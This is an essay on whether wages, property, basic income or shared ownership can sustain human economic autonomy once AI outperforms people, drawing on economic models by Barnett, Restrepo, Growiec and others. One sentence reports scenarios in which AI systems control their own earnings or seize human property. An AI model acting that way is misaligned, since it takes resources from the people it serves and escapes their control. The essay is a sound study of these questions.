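# What sustains human economic autonomy when AI systems outperform humans

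## What economic autonomy is, and how wages support it today

Economic autonomy is the ability to live by one's own economic choices: where to work, what to buy, whom to deal with, and how much to save. Most adults in industrial countries who have it get it by working for pay. If AI systems come to do almost all valuable work better and more cheaply than people, wages could stop supporting most households. People might then live on savings or other property, regular cash payments from the state, or a share in jointly owned machines and companies. They might also rely on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying or negotiating on someone's behalf. Whether any of these could replace wages depends on what wages do now, which includes much more than covering basic expenses.

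A hypothetical insurance claims processor at an Ohio hospital earns $48,000 a year, rents an apartment, owns a car and has $8,000 in the bank. Her pay covers her rent and food. Other hospitals and insurers also need people who know billing codes, so she can leave, and because her manager knows that, she gets some consideration even while she stays. A bank will lend her money for a house against her future pay. The philosopher Karl Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, describes a loan as a promise to work for someone else's benefit, and she can make that promise because she has work to offer. A strike by her and her colleagues would have force because claims would pile up and the hospital would lose money.

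The government also has a stake in her job, because income and payroll taxes supply most US federal revenue, and a government short of money benefits when she is employed and well paid. It also has a reason to educate her. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, the British economist James Meade (1964) treats schooling as an investment that pays out through earnings. He cites US figures for 1957 in which the capital invested in education made up 40 per cent of all physical and educational capital. Meade adds that education has other benefits, both for the educated person and for the neighbours. If the price of skilled work collapsed, those benefits would remain, but there would no longer be a commercial case for paying for education.

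Saving depends closely on wages. Meade writes the yearly growth rate of a person's property as k = S(E + VK)/K, where K is the property, V its rate of return, E the person's earnings and S the fraction of income saved. Growth is therefore the sum of SE/K, which comes from work, and SV, which comes from property. Suppose the claims processor saves 5 per cent of her income and gets a 4 per cent return. Her wage then adds 30 per cent to her savings in a year, and the return on them adds 0.2 per cent. For a billionaire, whose earnings are tiny relative to the fortune, most of the growth comes from property. Meade concludes that earnings narrow the gap between the extremes of wealth, while the higher returns on large fortunes widen it. If E is zero, a person who starts with no property has no income to save.

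American households get most of their income from work. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, employees' pay and benefits have in recent years made up roughly three fifths of personal income, and the earnings of people who run their own unincorporated businesses about 8 per cent. Interest, dividends and rent make up about a fifth, and transfers such as Social Security and Medicare a little under a fifth. (These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the Bureau then subtracts what workers and employers pay into social insurance.) These are national totals, and the typical household gets far less than a fifth of its income from interest, dividends and rent, because a minority owns most of the property that produces them.

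### Five questions

Autonomy is a vague term, but five questions make it specific enough to compare a wage with a dividend, a cash grant or an AI agent.

1. Income: is there enough to live on?
2. Refusal: can the person turn down a given employer, landlord or supplier and still manage?
3. Control: does she control any asset, in the sense that she can use it, sell it or decide what others do with it?
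4. Security: who can take the support away, and how easily?
5. Judgement: can she judge her options, herself or through an adviser who serves her?

At least while hospitals are hiring, the claims processor has a fairly good income and some ability to refuse work she doesn't want. She controls a car and a small bank balance. Her employer can dismiss her but cannot stop her from earning elsewhere, although a recession or a machine that reads billing codes could. She understands her trade well enough to judge a job offer, but she might not be able to judge a mortgage contract.

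Macedo's *Introduction* to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's lectures on employers' power describes her disagreement with the economist Tyler Cowen about how much the freedom to quit is worth. Anderson argues that many workers would lose so much by quitting that their bosses hold something like a dictator's authority over them, even over their speech and private conduct outside working hours. Cowen doubts that workers lose so much by leaving, and says large firms tend to protect their workers' dignity, partly to attract and keep good people. Anderson replies that workers get respect and autonomy roughly in proportion to their market value, and that those at the bottom face wage theft and unpredictable schedules. Both arguments make good treatment depend at least partly on employers wanting workers, so both imply that workers would be worse off if employers stopped wanting them.

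### Income, property or public institutions

The emphasis on refusal comes from Widerquist, who defines freedom as the power to say no. Widerquist calls a person "propertyless" if she lacks independent access to enough resources to meet her basic needs. A tenant farmer who must work for a landlord to eat is propertyless, but a subsistence farmer with land open to her is not, even if she works all day.

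Widerquist illustrates the point with a parable. A student comes home to Nevada and finds that a casino now covers the whole state. It consists of many small houses with different owners, and any of them will offer the student a job. The student can avoid any single house but has to work for one of them to have food and a place to sleep. Reformers then turn the casino into a democratic cooperative with fair pay, but the student still has to work for it or starve. Widerquist argues that neither a choice of masters nor a just master makes someone free. In Widerquist's view, people need a way to live without serving anybody, which could be provided in several ways: leave enough resources open to all, divide ownership so that everyone has enough, or have the owners pay the rest enough to buy what they need. Widerquist proposes the last of these, as a basic income.

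The worry behind the question about security comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. A servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end tomorrow. Political theorists call this the republican idea of freedom, and they disagree about what it requires at work. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* attributes to Pettit and Frank Lovett the view that free markets and existing regulation would be enough to counter an employer's domination if backed by an unconditional basic income that makes it possible to quit. It contrasts them with "workplace republicans", who reject this view and want workers to have a voice, and some control, inside the firm.

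The economist Amartya Sen argues for looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, because the same sum of money goes much further for a healthy person than for one who needs a wheelchair and a carer. So no single figure is "enough to live on" for everyone. Sen's approach also explains why judgement belongs on the list, because a person hardly has an option that she cannot understand or compare with others.

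These writers disagree about whether income is enough for autonomy. Widerquist thinks it is, as long as it comes without conditions. Meade thought people also need property. He argued that a man with property "can always live for a time on his capital", so he can stand up to employers and public authorities, while a man without property has to keep earning or keep qualifying for benefits. Taxes and transfers could make the two men's incomes equal and still leave them unequal in power and status.

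Claassen, in *Property and Political Power*, reconstructs a position between these. On this position, autonomy requires a sphere in which one need not ask anyone's permission. Some property helps secure that sphere, but each person needs only enough, not necessarily as much as her neighbour. The philosopher John Christman, whom Claassen discusses, separates control rights (to use, alter or consume a thing) from income rights (to sell it or make money with it), and ties autonomy to control rights. On that view, a secure lease may support autonomy as well as ownership does, and a right to treatment in a public hospital may support it better than the money to buy treatment. Claassen also warns those who would rely on private wealth that people with holdings large enough to invest can buy political power, through lobbying for instance, and use it against everyone else's small holdings.

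In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that investment determines what a society will become, but that under capitalism nobody decides the course of investment. It emerges from many investors guessing about profits and copying one another. Cordelli considers this the main problem, and giving every citizen some shares would not change it. Cordelli wants public planning of the larger investment decisions and public control of credit, with consumption and the choice of jobs left to individuals. In one argument, Cordelli imagines a trustworthy, transparent machine that responds to reasons and makes the big decisions for people. Cordelli holds that something would still be wrong, because people could not regard the resulting life as their own work. This argument challenges the hope that a good enough AI adviser could settle the question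 of judgement.

Widerquist's parable is a fair reply to Cordelli, since the democratic cooperative in it was also a master. Meade's case for property needs a qualification. Claassen defines property as a right against other people with respect to a thing, and such a right protects an owner only as far as courts and police uphold it. A government that can cancel a monthly payment can also tax or seize a share portfolio. That is usually harder to do, and the owner can spend or move her capital in the meantime, but the difference is one of degree and varies by country.

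### Meade's arithmetic and some terms

Capital means assets that produce income, such as machines, data centres, software, buildings and shares in the firms that own them. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as a second oven does for a baker with too many orders. They are substitutes if one can take the other's place. Most machines so far have been substitutes for some workers and complements to others. Under full automation, machines could do every task needed for production.

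In 1964, Meade described how automation could reduce labour's share of income, an outcome he thought possible but not certain. Efficiency requires a wage close to what one additional worker adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. The amount a country has to distribute depends on output per head, the average product. Automation could raise the average product a great deal while the marginal product lagged behind or even fell, and the difference would go to owners.

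A rough calculation for Britain in 1959 shows how the labour share affects the concentration of income. The 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes received 66 per cent of all income from property but only 17 per cent of all earnings. If q is the labour share, their part of total income is 0.66(1 − q) + 0.17q. With q at 85 per cent, about where Meade put it, they get 24 per cent. With q at 75 per cent, they get 29 per cent, even though asset ownership is unchanged. At q = 0, they would get 66 per cent. Meade compared a Britain near this extreme to Mauritius, then a poor sugar island where a few estate owners held most of the best land and labour was plentiful. An automated Britain would be a rich version of it, with a few immensely wealthy owners and a large class of servants.

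Meade considered four remedies. Minimum wages set by unions or by law would either leave some people without work or crowd them into the worst-paid jobs. A welfare state could keep wages flexible and even out incomes, but it would need very high tax rates and leave property ownership as unequal as before. Meade therefore asked for closer study of the other two, a "property-owning democracy" in which every citizen has a moderate holding, and a socialist state that owns productive property. In a property-owning democracy, work would become more a matter of choice, and unpleasant jobs would have to pay very well to attract anyone. Insurance companies and investment trusts would pool the small holdings to spread the risk, and specialists would choose the investments. Citizens would have an income and an asset they could sell, but rather little say over what the machines are used for.

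Today's proposals are broadly similar. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, and belongs with the welfare state. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person income-producing assets, such as shares, as in Meade's property-owning democracy. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns may fund public services or payments to citizens. This makes it closer to Meade's socialist state, although many non-socialist governments have one.

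### How near full automation is

AI systems already do long stretches of skilled work. The evaluation group METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled human would need. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and the November update, which adds much longer tasks, finds some capabilities still improving exponentially. Models do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasts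 differ by more than a decade. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance that a burst of self-accelerating progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil about 20 per cent.

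The gap comes largely from disagreement over whether AI systems can keep improving AI research without more computing hardware or new data from the world. Erdil thinks the evidence that they can is thin. It is also uncertain how quickly capabilities in the lab will lead to job losses. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no company's lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. Even Erdil, the more cautious of the two forecasters, expects AI in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, although physical work is often thought to be safer from automation.

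## Whether wages can still support people: what the economic models show

People would still have useful work to do even if machines outperformed them at every task. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade. Suppose an AI system at the Ohio hospital can process 100 insurance claims or answer 20 patient calls in an hour, while the claims processor can process 5 claims or answer 4 calls. The system is better at both jobs, but answering a call takes it as long as processing 5 claims, while a call takes her only as long as processing 1.25. If she spends an hour on calls instead of claims, the hospital loses the 5 claims she would have processed. Her 4 calls save the system 12 minutes, enough to process 20 claims. The hospital therefore processes 15 more claims and answers just as many calls.

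When a worker's hour on the phone saves a hospital twelve minutes of machine time, the hospital has no reason to pay her more than those twelve minutes would cost. If the system rents for $50 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $5, she can earn up to $1, even though calls are still the best use of her time. Both sides gain from trade under comparative advantage, but Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the principle doesn't determine how they divide the gain. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool to demonstrate the principle for people and AI systems, has acknowledged that comparative advantage is not enough to ensure that people flourish.

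Working horses are the usual illustration. When tractors and trucks spread in the twentieth century, horses could still pull carts, and farmers could always have found some job where using a horse would free up an engine. But once the horses' work was worth less than their feed, stabling and care, owners stopped breeding them and their numbers collapsed.

The comparison is imperfect because horses owned nothing, so they received none of the profits from trucks, and they could not vote for pensions. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that horses could not use the new technology, and that people who own AI systems will spend some of their gains on things other people make. These differences protect some people much more than others. Someone who is propertyless in Widerquist's sense has no gains to spend, so she would depend on her vote and on what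 owners choose to buy from her.

### Barnett's model: more workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard formula to show how wages could fall that far. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Barnett defines it, can take over from people in every task, including physical ones and any that firms invent later. Deploying it is therefore like adding workers. Total output is

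Y = A·K^b·L^a

where A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour, including the work of AI systems. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour:

w = a·A·K^b·L^(a−1)

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage. More capital raises it. The exponents a and b add up to less than 1 because production also needs land, which investment cannot increase.

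For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while capital stays the same, the wage falls to 100^(−0.4), or about 16 per cent, of its old level. If capital also grows by a factor of 100, the wage still falls to 100^(0.3−0.4) = 100^(−0.1), or about 63 per cent, of its old level, because each worker has as many machines as before but only a hundredth of the land.

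Better technology can reverse this. Raising A by about 58 per cent would restore the original wage, and tripling A would nearly double it. Labour as a whole still receives 60 per cent of output in each case, but people now supply only a hundredth of the labour, so their share is 0.6 per cent. A worker's pay could double while people's share of national income fell almost to zero. Much of the dispute about AI and wages comes from confusing workers' pay with people's share of income.

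Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives, because AI systems would speed up research and help build roads and factories. In the long run, Barnett expects technology to run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once productivity stops growing, adding more AI workers pushes wages down. In a purely human economy, wages below subsistence would eventually shrink the workforce and make labour scarce again, raising wages. This limit on how far wages can fall disappears with AI systems, which need only energy and hardware. Their owners might also outbid farmers for land, which would make food more expensive.

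In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses, since the formula contains no dates and an argument about the limits of physics is little help in predicting wages in 2045. The nearer-term danger is that AI systems multiply faster than the things they need to work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. Barnett also stresses that the forecast covers only wages, and that people might live on dividends or public support.

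### Restrepo's model: the price of a replacement

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a less gloomy conclusion about pay but an equally stark one about labour's share of income. In his model, AGI is the knowledge of how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing resources ("compute"). Each task requires its own amount of compute, and the total supply of compute grows without limit.

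Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. If only people did some bottleneck task, its output would fall behind the rest of the economy and its price would rise until it was worth automating, so the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not prevent this, because a large enough trading partner, in this case the data centre, produces both goods and sets their relative price.

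People can keep working alongside the machines, and their wage equals the cost of the compute they save. The claims processor described above, for example, takes the job in which replacing her would use the most compute, and she earns the price of that compute. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

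Wages therefore stop rising with the economy. As compute grows, nearly all income goes to its owners, and labour's share approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, while all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. On these figures, billions of human brains still have at least several thousand times the computers' total capacity. Restrepo gives a long-run ceiling of 10^54 for computers, which would make the human contribution negligible. However, replacing a person's work may take far less computing than a brain does, in which case labour's share would fall much sooner.

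Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, their output would be worth what they used to earn. If the wider economy already uses its workers efficiently, the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must be adding at least that much where they are.

The proof holds only if people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, it has to compete with data centres for it, and wages could fall as Barnett describes. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. But workers who own no land would get none of the rent.

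In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, so it is unclear whether workers would gain by going from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. Total wages can also rise while particular groups lose a lot. In Restrepo's account, people with a given skill earn a premium as long as machines cannot do at least one of their tasks. If better algorithms suddenly let machines do that last task, their pay drops at once to the cost of replacing them when compute is plentiful, and falls gradually when compute is scarce.

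Suppose Restrepo is right and the claims processor still makes $48,000 a year. She would have enough to live on, and she could leave a bad manager, since any other hospital would pay her the price of the compute she saves. But a strike would lose its force, because the hospital could rent more machine time with what it had been paying the strikers. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of leverage. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy they would not be missed. Her income would also be less secure. If engineers halved the computing needed to answer a call, the most she could earn by answering calls would halve too, however well she did it. She would have good reason to buy property while she could still save from her wage.

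### Whether any essential task still needs a person

The speed of automation matters as well as its end point. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) compares the rate at which firms automate tasks with the rate at which the economy could grow on capital alone. Suppose the latter is 5 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily one can stand in for another, is 0.5. The paper's formulas then give wage growth of 2 per cent a year when the automation rate is 1 per cent, and 5 per cent when it is 2.5 per cent. Faster automation than that reduces wage growth, which is back to 2 per cent at an automation rate of 4 per cent. Above 5 per cent, wages stop growing in the long run and labour's share of income goes to zero.

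Automation raises wages up to a point. It lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks, with more and more machines to help them. But if automation outpaces the build-up of capital, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks and wages fall.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sets out scenarios that differ mainly in whether any essential task still needs a person. Production in its model combines two complementary inputs, physical capital (including computers and robots) and the cognitive work that directs it, which people or AI software can supply. The table shows each input's long-run share of income if governments do nothing.

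| Scenario in Growiec and colleagues | Essential tasks that need people | Human work | Physical capital | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | All | Stable, above zero | Stable, below 100% | Tends to 0 |
| Partial automation | Some | Stable, above zero | Stable, below 100% | Tends to 0 |
| Full automation | None | Tends to 0 | Tends to 100% | Tends to 0 |

The long-run shares are the same under partial automation as when AI is only a tool. When AI takes over some tasks, people move to the rest, and as the automated tasks become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to what only people can do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which is why a haircut costs more in a rich country than in a poor one even though it takes just as long. AI software may earn a great deal for a while, but it loses its value once it is abundant and human work limits production. Under full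 automation, hardware becomes the constraint, since anyone with the software can copy it onto every available machine. Owning chips and robots would then matter more than owning the software.

In this model, labour keeps a stable share of income if nearly all essential tasks are automated, but gets no share if all of them are. Even a stable share does not ensure a living for everyone, because people who lose their jobs may be unable to do the tasks that remain. Growiec and colleagues also describe economies in which AI systems control their own earnings or seize human property. Redistribution among people would matter little or not at all in those economies.

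Physical work is the most likely to keep needing people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's analysis by assuming that perception and movement take far more compute to automate than reasoning. If the gap is large enough relative to the supply of compute, people keep doing the physical bottleneck tasks for a long time, and labour keeps part of national income. They keep doing them forever only if the tasks are impossible to automate or the supply of compute stops growing. Robots that fold laundry are expected as early as 2027, so it seems unwise to rely on physical work being impossible to automate.

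### How special the zero-share result is

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht calls a labour share of zero a "knife-edge". Albrecht was answering *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), in which Trammell and Patel expect AI to concentrate income among owners of capital. According to Albrecht, labour's share could reach zero either if machines became perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grew without limit while people still earned something.

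Growth can continue without limit only if investors always find it worthwhile to add machines, however many there already are. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for putting off spending. They also have to recover the value their machines lose, which could be 30 per cent a year for advanced AI hardware because new models quickly make old ones obsolete. New machines would therefore have to keep returning about 33 per cent a year. If returns fell below that, investors would stop adding to their stock of machines, perhaps when capital was receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

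Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not by itself bring labour's share to zero, but Restrepo's model is a counterexample to Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. Machines can replace people in every task in that model, yet people still earn the price of the compute they save. Labour's share vanishes there because compute grows without limit, an assumption that Thompson and colleagues give reason to doubt. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018, although the parallel chips used for AI have done better. The obsolescence argument is weaker than it looks. Old chips lose value because new ones do more for the money, so an investor's loss comes with cheaper computing for everybody.

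To judge what a final labour share of 20 per cent or zero would mean for a household, one also needs to know how large the economy is and who gets the wages. If labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent, average pay would double if output per head grew sixfold, but halve if it grew by only 50 per cent.

Albrecht says Krier reaches basically the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in *And once they take our jobs*, Krier argues that people keep a role as long as a person working with an AI system does even slightly better than the system alone. Krier expects this to continue until people get in the way, compute is highly abundant, the bottlenecks are gone and nobody wants anything from a human being. But Krier has in mind a period of 10 to 20 years. *And once they take our jobs* objects that slow human partners could start to do more harm than good much sooner, and that only a few might be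 needed. New wants do not necessarily create human jobs either, since AI systems could satisfy them too. Under full automation, only one of Krier's supports for human work remains, which is demand for things people value because a person made them.

### AI that needs a human in the loop

In Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs's work, which Luis Garicano summarises in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), employment and income depend on whether compute is scarce and whether AI can finish a job without a person. If compute is scarce relative to the problems worth solving, everyone has work, because human time saves compute. If compute is abundant and AI is autonomous, people who know less than the AI become unemployed, those who know more handle the exceptions, and most income goes to whoever controls the supply of problems. If compute is abundant but every job still needs a person, human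 time is the only scarce input. All income then goes to workers, and the gap between experts and novices narrows.

Radiology is Garicano's example of a job that still needs a person. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Garicano reported in September 2025 that both demand for radiologists and their wages were at all-time highs. Scans in real hospitals vary more than those in the benchmarks, and liability rules keep a doctor involved.

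Garicano argues that autonomous AI need not make people redundant, even when it is abundant, because firms can create new tasks for it. Somebody has to specify each task, supply the data and check the result. If that costs $60 per task and the AI produces an average of $90 of value, firms create more tasks until all available compute is in use and its price has risen to $30 per task. Human time then has a price too, because it saves compute. On this argument, people would become redundant, as horses did, only if AI were autonomous, compute exceeded the available work, and new tasks cost too much to create.

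Like comparative advantage, this establishes only that the wage is positive, and it may still be very small. Full automation would also remove the technical reasons for keeping a human in the loop, since a fully capable system could read the scan, explain it and check its own work. The radiologist's job would last only if the law required it or patients insisted on a doctor. A rule that a person must sign every diagnosis could support good incomes, but a legislature could repeal it, and hospital owners would save money if it did. The radiologist's wage would then be vulnerable to political decisions, much as a government benefit is.

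### The demand for things made by people

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects work to survive because "Humans Want Humans". He argues that listeners value a podcast partly because a particular person is speaking, and that plentiful AI art will make human art more desirable. He also points out that agriculture's share of American employment fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent now, and that the displaced workers' descendants found better-paid jobs nobody had imagined.

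The history of farming is weak evidence about full automation, because those descendants moved into work that machines could not do. The taste for human work is a better argument, since no improvement in machines can turn their products into human ones. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, shows how powerful even a mild taste could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

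u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work she enjoys. Machine-made goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction, and human work only one. But another machine-made good adds less and less as they become plentiful, and its price falls accordingly. With L at 1, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10.

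Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. One reason is that a human concert takes up an evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people may turn down even a free concert. People may also spend their money on other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches. Countries and companies may keep buying weapons or legal services to have more than their rivals, however much they already have.

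Trammell's most important objection is that the formula keeps the list of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend almost everything on singers, but people invented cars and telephones. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, even though many people love it, because competitors invented hundreds of alternatives. AI systems could invent new products much faster than people have.

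This is an argument by analogy, and Trammell concedes that it could fail. People still pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger machines. But entertainment is a poor basis for mass employment, because one performer can serve millions of people. Thompson is optimistic about podcasting because individuals can reach large audiences, but that also means an audience needs few podcasters. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Care and hospitality could employ more people, because each worker looks after only a few customers at a time. Wages in these jobs would depend on how much the owners of machines wanted human company, and on whether cash payments or shared ownership let everyone else buy it too.

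### Evidence from the labour market

A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides informed opinion on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities than it eliminates.

There are signs that AI is displacing workers. Garicano cites payroll data showing that early-career employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) recounts Jack Dorsey's announcement in February 2026 that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. However, an employer's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, and one company's cuts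 do not show what happens to total employment. Garicano also cites a study of customer-support agents in which an AI assistant helped the least experienced most, and Growiec and colleagues, writing in September, still found AI's economic effects disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In its model, wages are highest at a particular labour share. The paper estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above that share, so further automation should raise wages there. Below it, a further fall in labour's share would lower wages, so the result doesn't imply that wages would hold up if labour's share were close to zero.

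All of this evidence comes from economies in which many essential tasks still need people, so it can't show what full automation would do. The models disagree more about what happens once none of those tasks need people than about the present. An early sign of the economy Restrepo models would be an occupation in which pay falls along with the price of the computing that could do the same work.

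## Living on savings: the argument of "Capital in the 22nd Century"

A worker who expects her wage to fall can try to buy capital while she still earns one. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argue that almost everything would still end up with the people who were richest when machines replaced labour, or with their heirs, unless governments prevented it. The title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

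Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people bought more tools, each tool earned less and the workers who used them became more valuable. Trammell and Patel also compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price of water eventually falls so far that their combined income drops, and everyone else gets cheap water. Most research supports this account. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

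Full automation would remove the correction. If robots need no workers to operate them, the billionth robot can still earn a good return, and the share of income going to owners approaches 100 per cent. A person's income then depends on how much capital she starts with, how much of the return she reinvests and how high that return is. The gap between people who are ahead on all three and everyone else widens, and saving by the rich no longer raises wages enough to slow this. Trammell and Patel allow that wages could still be very high, as in Restrepo's model, and they do not predict when any of this will happen.

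### Who owns capital today

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every American's wealth consisted of shares in a single fund that owned all the country's capital, the income figure would rise to match the wealth figure of 0.75 as wages dwindled. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

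Wealth has become a little more concentrated since "Capital in the 22nd Century" appeared. Beren reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) that the richest 1 per cent of households held 32.5 per cent of US household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. The next 9 per cent held 36.4 per cent, the next 40 per cent held 28.8 per cent, and the bottom half held 2.3 per cent. The Gini coefficient for households would be 0.75 even if wealth were equal within each of these four groups, so the true figure must be higher.

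Shares in public companies are even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient well over 0.9, because in 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of households held 54 per cent of households' public shares and the poorer half held 1 per cent. They note that the proportion of Americans with no shares had been falling and was 42 per cent in 2022. It has since risen to 44 per cent, even counting shares in funds and retirement accounts, according to figures in Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026).

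"Capital in the 22nd Century" says that about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, which looks too high. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of family finances, the median family in the poorest quarter had $1,700, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), so no more than about one family in eight had nothing or less. The difference hardly matters to families in the poorest quarter, since $1,700 would pay for about six weeks at $15,000 a year. Three years earlier, their median had been $3,800.

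Income inequality, by contrast, fell slightly between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). But the 2022 survey recorded incomes from 2021, when Americans cashed in more capital gains than in any other year since at least 1979, so high incomes were bound to look lower in the next survey.

### Why a cheap house is poor protection

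For most families outside the top tenth, the main asset is a home. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to benefiting from automation. Nobody uses it to make robots, computers or energy, and the very rich will not bid for a single-family home on the edge of Kansas City as they might for a famous beach. The land itself adds little, since the $411,000 price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The buyer mostly pays for a building that slowly wears out, or for the chance to live near other people and their jobs.

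High returns elsewhere would also push house prices down. If a house saves its owner $9,000 a year in rent, an investor who can get 5 per cent elsewhere would pay up to $180,000 for it, ignoring repairs and future rent increases. If shares in robot factories return 20 per cent, the same investor would pay no more than $45,000. An owner with a $100,000 mortgage would then owe more than twice what the house was worth. The housing crash of the late 2000s is a precedent. It cut the bottom half's share of national wealth to below 1 per cent, as Beren notes, from a peak of 4.1 per cent in 1992.

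Someone who owns a house without a mortgage can go on living in it. She needs less income than a tenant, and no landlord can evict her. But she still needs some income, and by the time she wants to sell the house and buy shares, the money may not buy many.

### How much is enough

Suppose a household spends $15,000 a year and its savings earn 20 per cent a year after inflation. That would be an extraordinary return today, but Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. The savings last indefinitely if the return covers the spending, so the household needs

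spending ÷ return = $15,000 ÷ 0.20 = $75,000

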